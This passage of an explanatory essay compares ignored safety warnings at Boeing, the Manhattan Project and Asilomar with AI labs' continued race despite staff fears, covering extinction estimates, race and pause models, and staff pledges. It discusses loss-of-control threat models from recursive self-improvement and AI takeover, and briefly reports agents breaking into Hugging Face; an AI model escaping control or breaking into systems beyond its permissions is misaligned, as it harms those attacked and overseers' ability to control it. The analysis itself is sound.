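A halt would have been expensive. The Committee estimated Boeing's profit on the MAX at $624 million to $780 million a month at peak production. Boeing would have postponed most of this profit rather than lost it, since airlines had ordered thousands of the planes. But late deliveries can anger customers and worry investors, and an executive who ordered a halt would have had to justify the expense without being certain that it prevented any harm.

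Pierson seems to have been right about the factory. The Seattle Times reported that by early September 2018 it was behind schedule on about 31,000 individual tasks, such as tests and installations. But the Committee found no evidence that the production problems Pierson identified contributed to either crash. If Boeing had stopped the line for a month and fixed all of them, the planes would still have had the same software.

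Another Boeing engineer had proposed a backup system for estimating airspeed, which might have helped pilots recognize a failed sensor. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because pilots might need extra training. In a 2020 letter to a Senate committee, the engineer recalled a manager saying in 2015, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." The engineer wrote this after the crashes, so it is weaker evidence than Pierson's emails or the 2016 survey.

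### The Manhattan Project: a poll with several majorities

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs were worried about a deliberate decision rather than an accident. On June 1, 1945, the government's Interim Committee concluded that the US should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, without warning. Ten days later, a group led by the physicist James Franck at the project's Chicago laboratory finished the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945). The Franck Report, as it is usually called, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it against Japan. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017), the signers expected that other countries could have nuclear weapons within ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon four years later, in 1949.

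Franck took the report to Washington, but the Interim Committee's panel of four scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, rejected a demonstration. They didn't think any demonstration was likely to end the war and, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Staff opinion was divided, and the scientists with the best access to the government disagreed with the report.

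Leo Szilard, who had helped start the bomb project, then organized *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). He and 69 colleagues asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless the US had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. They accepted that atomic attacks might be effective and might even become necessary. Another 67 scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, signed a version that called for a demonstration.

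Szilard's petition never reached Truman. Gest, who had signed the Oak Ridge version as a young chemist, traced its path in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. Szilard gave the papers to his superior, Arthur Compton, who passed them to Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols sent them to General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, and Groves's office delivered them to the War Department on August 1, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima. An official there filed them as secret. In a 1946 memo, a captain explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question, that the scientists had been able to give their views through the panel, and that the President was out of the country.

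Groves had a personal reason to be unsympathetic. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* shows that he was looking for grounds to act against Szilard while the petition was circulating.

Compton had also asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes, from about 250 people according to JF Ptak Science Books (2008). Each person chose one of five options:

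1. Use the bomb in whatever way would be militarily most effective (15%).
2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then another chance to surrender before full use (46%).
3. Give a demonstration in the US with Japanese representatives present, then another chance to surrender before full use (26%).
4. Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily (11%).
5. Keep it secret and don't use it in the war (2%).

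No option had a majority, so the result depended on which answers a reader added together.

| Reading of the poll | Options counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use it against Japan in a military setting | 1 and 2 | 61% |
| Demonstrate it, then offer a chance to surrender before full use | 2 and 3 | 72% |
| Demonstrate it before, or instead of, full use | 2, 3 and 4 | 83% |
| Accept military use, at least as a last resort | 1, 2 and 3 | 87% |

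All four sums are correct. Nichols used the first in a later book, and U.S. News and World Report used the second in 1960. In the cover letter that went to Groves with the petition, Nichols gave only the figures for the first two options and concluded that the scientists' papers "generally support the present plans".

The dispute is mostly about what the 46% meant by choosing "a military demonstration in Japan." The phrase could mean bombing a naval base or exploding a bomb over empty land, and the ballot didn't specify. A scientist who imagined the second would not have meant to support the attack on Hiroshima. The ballot also left out the petition's main demand, which was to publish the surrender terms first. A yes-or-no question about the actual plan, to bomb a city without warning, would have been much harder to misread.

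The petition, which had seventy signatures, might not have persuaded Truman even if officials had let it reach him. Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, disagreed with using the bomb without warning, and he met with Truman and argued against an invasion. Truman replied that he had given the invasion careful thought, and the plan didn't change. He later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it wouldn't be enough.

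The scientists had little power to stop the bomb. By the time they petitioned, they had done most of the work. CERN Courier notes that few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, even with Germany close to defeat. Because the project was secret, the scientists also couldn't appeal to the public or to a regulator.

### Asilomar: the worried people ran the laboratories

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to use DNA from a monkey virus that caused tumors in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, pointed out that the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut, and asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment.

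In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to pause two kinds of experiments. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. The letter also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up a committee to assess the risks and write guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause.

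About 150 people, mostly scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the experiments. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. The safest needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones required sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep deferring the most dangerous ones. The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, and researchers had to follow them to get NIH funding.

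The biologists had several advantages that Pierson and Szilard lacked. They ran the experiments themselves, so they could stop without persuading a boss. The pause applied to everyone, so a laboratory that waited didn't fall behind its rivals. It also covered only some experiments, for a limited time. Less money was at stake than a few years later, since Genentech, one of the first companies built on the technique, was founded in 1976.

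Even so, the scientists didn't all agree. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, argued at Asilomar for ending the moratorium, and Joshua Lederberg worried that provisional advice would become rigid law. Critics outside the field objected that scientists were setting the rules for their own work, and that the conference had mostly left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes.

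No recombinant organism is known to have caused an epidemic, and the NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as evidence of safety accumulated. The precautions may have prevented an accident, but the later evidence makes it more likely that most of the experiments posed little danger from the start. Nobody could have known that in 1974, and the pause delayed research by some months, a small loss in exchange for learning whether the experiments were dangerous.

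### What distinguishes the warning that worked?

The 737 MAX appears twice below because the engineers' questions and Pierson's warning concerned different dangers.

| Case | How specific was the warning? | Could the warners stop the work? | What would delay cost? | Could an outside body act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City, 2005 | General fear of a catastrophe, with likely causes | Most couldn't; the refinery's head could delay a start-up but didn't control the budget | Production at a very profitable refinery | Yes, but OSHA wasn't enforcing its rule |
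| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Poor maintenance and fear of reprisals, but nothing about the well | Perhaps for hazards on the rig, but not for repairs that needed Houston | About $1 million a day for BP | Yes, but the survey was confidential |
| 737 MAX software, 2016 | Very specific | No | A redesign, and possibly more pilot training | Yes, but Boeing wasn't fully open with the FAA about MCAS |
| 737 MAX factory, 2018 | Exhausted staff and skipped procedures, but no particular defect | No | Up to $26 million a day in postponed profit | Yes, but Pierson went to the FAA only after the second crash |
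| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Specific about the decision and its consequences | No | In the government's view, more deaths in a longer war | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Named types of experiments, with hypothetical harms | Yes | Months of research | Yes, the NIH funded much of the work |

Specific warnings didn't prevent the accidents. The MCAS engineers described the danger better than anyone in the other cases, and *Challenger*'s engineers warned the night before the launch that the cold was a threat. But vaguer warnings gave managers more room to choose the wrong remedy. Texas City's leaders responded to declining plant safety with campaigns to make workers follow rules.

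Most of these warnings failed even though they reached senior leaders. The Texas City warnings reached senior executives, and Pierson's reached the chief executive and the board before the second crash. The clearest exception is Szilard's petition, but Bard's failure suggests that delivering it might have made little difference.

Recombinant DNA was the only clear success, and the only case in which the people who saw the danger could stop the work. It's reasonable to think this mattered, but there was also less to lose from delay than in the other cases, and the funder was willing to write rules. With so few cases, we can't tell how much each factor contributed. A case in which the people who warned could stop the work, but delay would have meant large losses, would be more informative.

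### Why these cases can't show how often staff are right

Most of these warnings are public because of the disasters that followed. Investigators published the Telos findings after the explosion, and a whistleblower gave Boeing's survey to a committee investigating two crashes. The Lloyd's Register report was confidential until the rig sank, and would probably have stayed confidential if the well had held.

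Suppose 1,000 industrial plants survey their staff, and the results are alarming at 200 of them. Over the next few years, 1% of those 200 plants have a disaster, compared with 0.25% of the other 800, so there are two disasters in each group. A historian who studies all four disasters will find that staff had raised the alarm before two of them, and may conclude that managers should have known. But the other 198 plants with alarming results had no disaster, and their surveys remain unpublished.

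The staff's alarm in this example is useful evidence, since a plant with alarmed staff is four times as dangerous as one with calm staff. The historian can't discover this without data on the plants where nothing happened, and the same problem arises with known faults that never cause an accident.

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If a disaster would cost $2 billion, removing a 1% chance of it is worth up to $20 million. A manager whose staff report danger in a survey therefore has reason to consider repairs, even though a manager who ignores a similar survey at another plant may well avoid a disaster.

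Some alarming findings were not followed by a disaster. In 2004, BP's internal auditors reviewed safety audits of 35 of its business units, including the one that contained Texas City. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, they found widespread tolerance of rule-breaking and problems with leadership or accountability in 28 units. Most of those units did not have an explosion. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reported that British inspectors had found a culture of blame on four other Transocean rigs in the North Sea, none of which had a disaster like Deepwater Horizon's. These findings came from auditors and inspectors rather than surveys of staff, but they suggest that conditions like those before the two disasters were fairly common.

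Disaster histories can also make warnings look less effective than they are. If a refinery manager replaces a corroded pipe because of an alarming survey, there's no explosion or official investigation, and at most a few people know the warning worked. Asilomar is an exception because the scientists published their warning in a famous journal. A collection of mostly disasters will therefore contain mostly failed warnings, even if many others succeed.

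Hindsight also affects which parts of a warning people remember. After the blowout, newspapers emphasized the rig workers' fear of reprisals more than the inspectors' favorable overall verdict. Many readers of Pierson's emails will assume that he predicted the crashes, although he was worried about something else.

A regulator could get a better answer by collecting surveys from every refinery or rig as companies complete them, then checking years later which sites had serious accidents. Because disasters are rare, it would need data from many sites over many years, or counts of smaller events such as fires and leaks. Counting injuries would be easier but, as Texas City showed, could give the wrong answer.

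## Why do AI labs keep building what their own staff call dangerous?

The managers who overruled engineers at Thiokol and Boeing mostly didn't share the engineers' fears. Many managers at the leading AI labs say they are frightened too, which makes it harder to explain why the labs keep building the technology.

### What lab staff say

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In Coxon's view, OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe no rival would be as careful.

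Two people still working at Anthropic publicly backed much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means getting AI far more capable than people to pursue the goals its developers intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

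Staff at other labs have also given estimates. Neel Nanda's comes from a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The last two below come from Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*

| Who | Chance of human extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Ten years | None |
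| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Unspecified | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Unspecified | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 1% a year, and 70% over three years would be about 33%. The condition attached to Williams's figure explains some of that difference. But people who work with similar models evidently disagree a lot about how large the risk is, even when they agree that it's far too high.

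Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The worry is that AI will design better AI, which will design better AI still, until people can no longer follow or control the process. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

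Only seven of the 25 people worked at a frontier lab at the time, and another four had left one. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom they found through papers and workshops on related subjects or through personal connections, so the 20 out of 25 figure comes from a group with a special interest in the question. Academics in the group were more skeptical of explosive growth than lab researchers were.

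Extinction is seldom the main concern of AI researchers in general. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and only 3% named existential risk as their top worry. The other 97% may still take it seriously, since someone who puts extinction at 5% and widespread disinformation at 90% could sensibly name disinformation. The answers are also fairly old. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* summarized them in the autumn of 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

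Opinion may have shifted since then. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In an earlier survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), about four in ten opposed developing AI as fast as possible, and 29% were in favor. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, because a person can oppose maximum speed and still be happy with the current speed. The "slowing or stopping" figure also combines people who want very different things, much as SailPoint combined "yes" with "not yet".

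### When the deciders agree with the raters

Marks's remark about seniority is the opposite of what Feynman found at NASA, where managers were much less worried than many engineers. The remark is one person's impression, and senior staff may just feel freer to talk. But Coxon had a similar impression. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a post in which Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private.

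Some lab leaders have also spoken publicly about slowing AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters about "the need to pace it", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand lab employees asking for tools to slow AI development across all companies. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee in September and said he shared the fear of rapid self-improvement (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)). By November, he was predicting a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months and calling for a pause, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

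Meanwhile, the labs keep working toward the technology these people fear. Pachocki has urged labs to slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. But OpenAI aims to build a truly automated AI researcher in less than two years, according to Yang's article *AI面临失控？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

The people at the top of AI labs repeat the warnings themselves, so a failure of warnings to reach them can't explain why the labs keep building. Normalization doesn't fit very well either, because people who have come to accept a danger don't usually ask governments for help in slowing down, even though an executive can describe a danger accurately and still be used to it, as NASA's paperwork showed.

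### Why neither lab slows down alone

The labs say they keep building because they are in a race. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and Axios compared the situation to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two equally capable labs each decide whether to race or slow down. Each lab values winning safely at 100 points, a safe win by its rival at 20, and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both slow down, 30% if both race, and 25% if only one races. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 60 points on average. A lab that races against one that slows down always wins.

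| | Lab B slows | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows | A gets 54, B gets 54 | A gets 15, B gets 75 |
| Lab A races | A gets 75, B gets 15 | A gets 42, B gets 42 |

If B slows, A gets 75 points by racing and 54 by slowing. If B races, A gets 42 by racing and 15 by slowing. B faces the same payoffs, so each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They both race and get 42 points each, although both would prefer the 54 they'd each get if both slowed down.

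Warnings from staff don't help much here. If the safety teams convince both labs that every probability in the example is 20 percentage points too low, a joint slowdown is worth 42 points to each lab and a joint race only 30. But each lab still does better by racing, whatever its rival does, because racing against a slower rival is worth 55 points and slowing down alone is worth 11. So both labs still race.

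Labs also face financial pressure to keep building. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that many researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while their labs "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue. A lab that slows down alone could lose customers and then be unable to pay for computing power, even if nobody ever builds superintelligence.

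Governments face a similar choice. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the US Treasury answered calls for a pause with "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, who wrote *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* in September, also thinks competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

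### More teams and more information

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analyzed a race among n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

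A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

The model has an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change by itself. How much safety the winner chooses depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any capability, even its own, every team chooses s = μ/(ne).
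- If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1).
- If everyone knows everything, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

If a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses full safety. The third result follows from the second team's options. It can overtake a leader with safety s only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which is worth doing if s − Δ is greater than the s(1 − e) it gets by losing. So the leader is secure as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and a leader with a small lead has to give up a lot of safety to stay secure.

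With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when capability matters much more than cutting corners. In one such case (μ = 10), where each team knows only its own capability, adding a third team lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.7% because the winner is more likely to be so capable that it doesn't need to cut corners.

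Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger in their model, where a race is always safest if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less reason to take risks than one that knows a rival is just behind. Knowing only its own capability can lead a team to take more or less risk than knowing everyone's. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are known to everyone. Publishing test scores could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much the labs mind losing.

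### What would break the race argument?

In both models, labs care a great deal about who wins. In the two-lab example, if each lab valued a rival's safe victory at more than about 67 points instead of 20, neither would gain by racing once the other had slowed down. Both could then slow down without enforcement, provided each trusted the other to do so. Coxon's description of Anthropic suggests why this is difficult. A lab that believes its rivals are reckless fears that losing to them would be unsafe, so concern about safety can make it race harder.

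The models also assume that slowing down alone achieves little, which may be wrong. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leading lab and a follower during a period of very fast AI progress. In its main version, racing leads to a global catastrophe with 80% probability, and a 24-month pause by both labs reduces this to 6.7%. A leader that pauses alone at the best time to work on safety still reduces it to 29%, and can pause for up to 12 months before the follower overtakes it. These probabilities depend heavily on the model's assumptions, but pausing alone also reduces the risk substantially if the period of fast progress lasts 36 months instead of 18. The probability of catastrophe is then 87% with racing, 49% if the leader pauses alone and 26% with the 24-month joint pause.

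Pausing also makes sense only if it reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a lab that learns nothing during a pause. If the lab's computing power stays the same, the pause only lengthens its exposure to a dangerous system. If its computing power keeps growing, the lab moves through later stages faster after resuming, so it spends less time exposed to them. In the paper's example, a pause of this kind reduces risk if it starts before month 12.8 and increases it if it starts later. Such a pause could also add risk if very fast progress is especially dangerous.

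In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, and only once. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a lab that had not yet won. If such accidents can hurt the lab that causes them, it has a selfish reason to slow down. The trade-off between safety and speed may also be weaker than the model assumes. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic claim that more powerful models are mostly better at doing what users intend, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. If the executives are right, some safety work helps a lab compete, so competition should encourage it.

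Finally, executives who say the race leaves them no choice are relying on payoffs like these, which labs can't calculate with any confidence. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyzes the choice between starting recursive self-improvement and holding back while another party faces the same choice, but argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

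Irving told Reuters that AI companies overplay how far this is purely a coordination problem. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down", he said. That seems right about small steps. A lab might lose the race by stopping for two years, but it's harder to believe it would lose by spending another month on tests.

### Better us than them

Some people at labs think that taking part makes the world safer. They would rather a careful lab built superintelligence than a careless one, if someone is going to build it anyway.

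Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful lab wins the race and 20% if one of its rivals does. If the careful lab stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls to 15%. But another strong competitor may also make every lab hurry. If that raises the risk by five percentage points whoever wins, joining no longer reduces the risk, and if it raises the risk by more, joining makes a catastrophe more likely.

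It's hard to know how much a lab has sped up its rivals, and its staff have a reason to underestimate the effect. They are also poor judges of who is careful, since if five labs each believe they are the most responsible, at least four are wrong. Outsiders have criticized Anthropic in particular on these grounds, as it has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety. In November 2026, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, treated the company as a cause of the danger.

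### Why worried researchers stay

A researcher has much less influence than a lab but can reason in much the same way. If someone nearly as good takes Coxon's job, the resignation hardly slows Anthropic down. The lab also loses a critic, as Hirschman's theory predicts.

This argument from replaceability is weakest for people with rare skills and for groups. A lab can replace one engineer in a few weeks but not 200 at once. This leverage may not last. A commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a collective work stoppage, suggested that progress may depend more on resources such as computing power and data than on researchers. The author replied that labs still need their researchers, but that researchers may be losing their chance to have a major effect. If AI takes over more of the research, staff who wait for the right moment to refuse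 could find that their refusal no longer matters.

Researchers also have a lot of money at stake. When Coxon resigned, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. At that price, an employee with a thousandth of one percent of the company would own $20 million. People with that much to gain from a company's growth may find it easier to believe that its growth is good for the world. But equity can't explain why they warn the public, since the warnings could lower the value of their shares. The money might even help some of them leave once they can sell.

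Selection may explain as much as any of these motives. People who think AI will be an ordinary technology have less reason to devote their careers to a frontier lab, and people who think building it is indefensible don't apply or don't stay. That leaves many people who expect AI to be enormously powerful and think it's acceptable to help build it. A survey of lab staff will find many who are worried, but we can't learn from it how many equally worried people refused the job.

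Selection continues inside the labs. The Jerusalem Post reported that in video interviews collected by the nonprofit Palisade Research, current and former employees said labs celebrate people who build new models more than those who urge caution. If so, we might expect senior staff to be less worried, but Marks says they are more worried. Both could be true if labs promote people who strongly believe in what AI can do, because that belief can make someone both keen to build it and afraid of it.

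The work-stoppage proposal cites an essay by Daniel Eth on why people who fear extinction from AI don't quit. Some think their own work isn't dangerous, and others think the benefits outweigh the risks.

### A pledge to stop together

The proposal is meant to solve the problem of acting alone. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months, but only if at least N employees at each frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. A website would confirm where they worked, keep their names secret until enough people had signed, and publish a running total for each lab without naming the lab.

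An employee who walks out alone runs a high risk of losing the job and has almost no effect. Under the pledge's condition, nobody has to walk out unless hundreds of others do too. A walkout that size would have a much larger effect, and employers would find it harder to punish everyone. Signing the pledge would also be stronger evidence of belief than signing an open letter, because the signers might have to walk out.

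Requiring N people at every lab makes the pledge fair but difficult to trigger. The proposal lists seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80% chance of reaching N, the chance that all seven would reach it is only 21%. But if the pledge left out less trustworthy labs, they could take the lead during a year-long stoppage. The same commenter estimated that they are two to five months behind.

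The pledge also faces practical obstacles. The author doesn't know of a risk-free way to verify a work email address, and an employer that learned who had signed could act before the pledge took effect. Researchers on H-1B visas who lose their jobs have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China could face worse than unemployment. The author suggests first surveying lab employees about which version they would sign, if any. The author argues that even a refusal would be useful, because it would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. But a refusal wouldn't show that researchers were content with the race, since they might fear for their visas or doubt that a few months would help.

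### Is talk of doom useful to the labs?

Some critics suspect that the warnings are a kind of advertising, since a company that says its product might end the world implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Any strict rules the warnings prompt could also hurt small competitors more than a rich lab.

Coxon anticipated this and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." The employees in Palisade's videos also said that their concern was sincere. Saying so proves little, but resigning just before an enormous share sale is better evidence of sincerity. Even if the critics are wrong about the motive, they could be right that the warnings benefit the company. Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves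 from lawsuits.

Another criticism is that fear of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports this view and lists discrimination, privacy and labor rights among the neglected problems. The concern is reasonable because time and political attention are limited, but whether fear of extinction actually reduces concern about present harms is an empirical question. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, 86% expressed substantial or extreme concern about disinformation, including deepfakes, so many of those who took extinction seriously must have worried about present harms too. Some remedies, such as testing models before release and reporting incidents, help with both.

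The critics' strongest argument is that the estimates have no sound basis. Feynman could check NASA's estimates against the record of earlier rockets, but there is no record of extinctions caused by AI. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects, in the same article, that the questions in surveys like Grace and colleagues' presuppose the risk. Klainerman, a mathematician, accepts that some AI systems can already improve their ability to improve themselves, but points out that this doesn't demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Critics were unconvinced when Anthropic warned in June 2026 that self-improvement might be close, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

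In November the independent evaluator METR reported that AI was speeding up AI research, and Mowshowitz describes many forecasters reconsidering their timelines in response. Research can speed up without becoming self-sustaining, and neither development would establish how likely extinction is. Hubinger's 10% is a judgment, and another well-informed person could reasonably say 1% or 40%.

But someone who rejects 10% as baseless has no better basis for a number close to zero. The exact figure may also matter little to the labs. In the two-lab example, both labs still race if we halve every probability of catastrophe, just as they did when we added 20 points. The figure matters more to people who could change the payoffs, such as legislators, because they have to decide how much economic benefit to give up for a slower race.

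## What have AI labs done when their own staff warned?

Staff at AI companies have made demands of their employers since at least 2018, and the employers have sometimes agreed. To tell whether a warning caused a change, we need to know what the staff asked for, what the company did next, and whether the company had another reason to do it.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to analyze drone footage. They wanted Google to leave the program and promise not to build technology for war. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google let the contract expire and published AI Principles, in which it said it wouldn't develop technology designed to cause harm or to enable surveillance that violated international norms. The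 protesters got most of what they wanted. Google had been defending the contract, so it's hard to explain the decision without the protests.

Google could also afford to give in. News reports put the contract's initial value at about $9 million, which might have been less than the cost of losing a few dozen machine learning researchers. Google's parent company took in more than $130 billion that year.

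The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google dropped it in February 2025, and its executives pointed to global competition for leadership in AI.

Staff protested again in 2026, with less success. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to resist too. They accused the government of trying to divide the companies, a strategy they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

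Google signed a deal with the Pentagon despite being warned by its own staff. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports the account of Alex Turner, a researcher who left Google DeepMind in June because of the deal. Turner sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it. Google signed while they waited."

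If Turner is right, the warning reached the top of the lab with a detailed alternative, but nobody had to answer it before Google signed. Staff may also have had less leverage than in 2018, because OpenAI was reportedly negotiating for the same business. There were also fewer signatories, split between two companies.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement required departing employees to promise not to criticize the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing their equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused. Within days, OpenAI said it wouldn't take anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise.

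In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the letter known as "A Right to Warn". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Don't enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks.
- Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
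- Don't retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI conceded the letter's first demand before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused that change. Kokotajlo's refusal probably contributed, as did a week of embarrassing headlines. The strongest response to the second demand came from California, where SB 53 required large developers to set up an anonymous channel for some of their staff. Reports made through it go to the company rather than to an independent body, so the law provides only part of what the signatories wanted.

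All four commitments were about speech. A company could have accepted every one of them without training a single model more slowly.

### Asking for tools to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, 2026, went further. Its signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and regulatory tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause. Such tools might let one country check whether another's labs had slowed down.

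SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. By August 2 there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI unit. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause"; they wanted the option of one later.

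OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Their endorsement is weak evidence of how they respond to staff, because the statement put the whole burden on the government. But one signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

OpenAI also signed a letter that is somewhat at odds with pacing. Willison lists the company among the later signatories of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which defends models that anyone can download. Pacing works badly for such models because nobody can recall them once they're public. The two positions are compatible as long as open models stay well behind the frontier.

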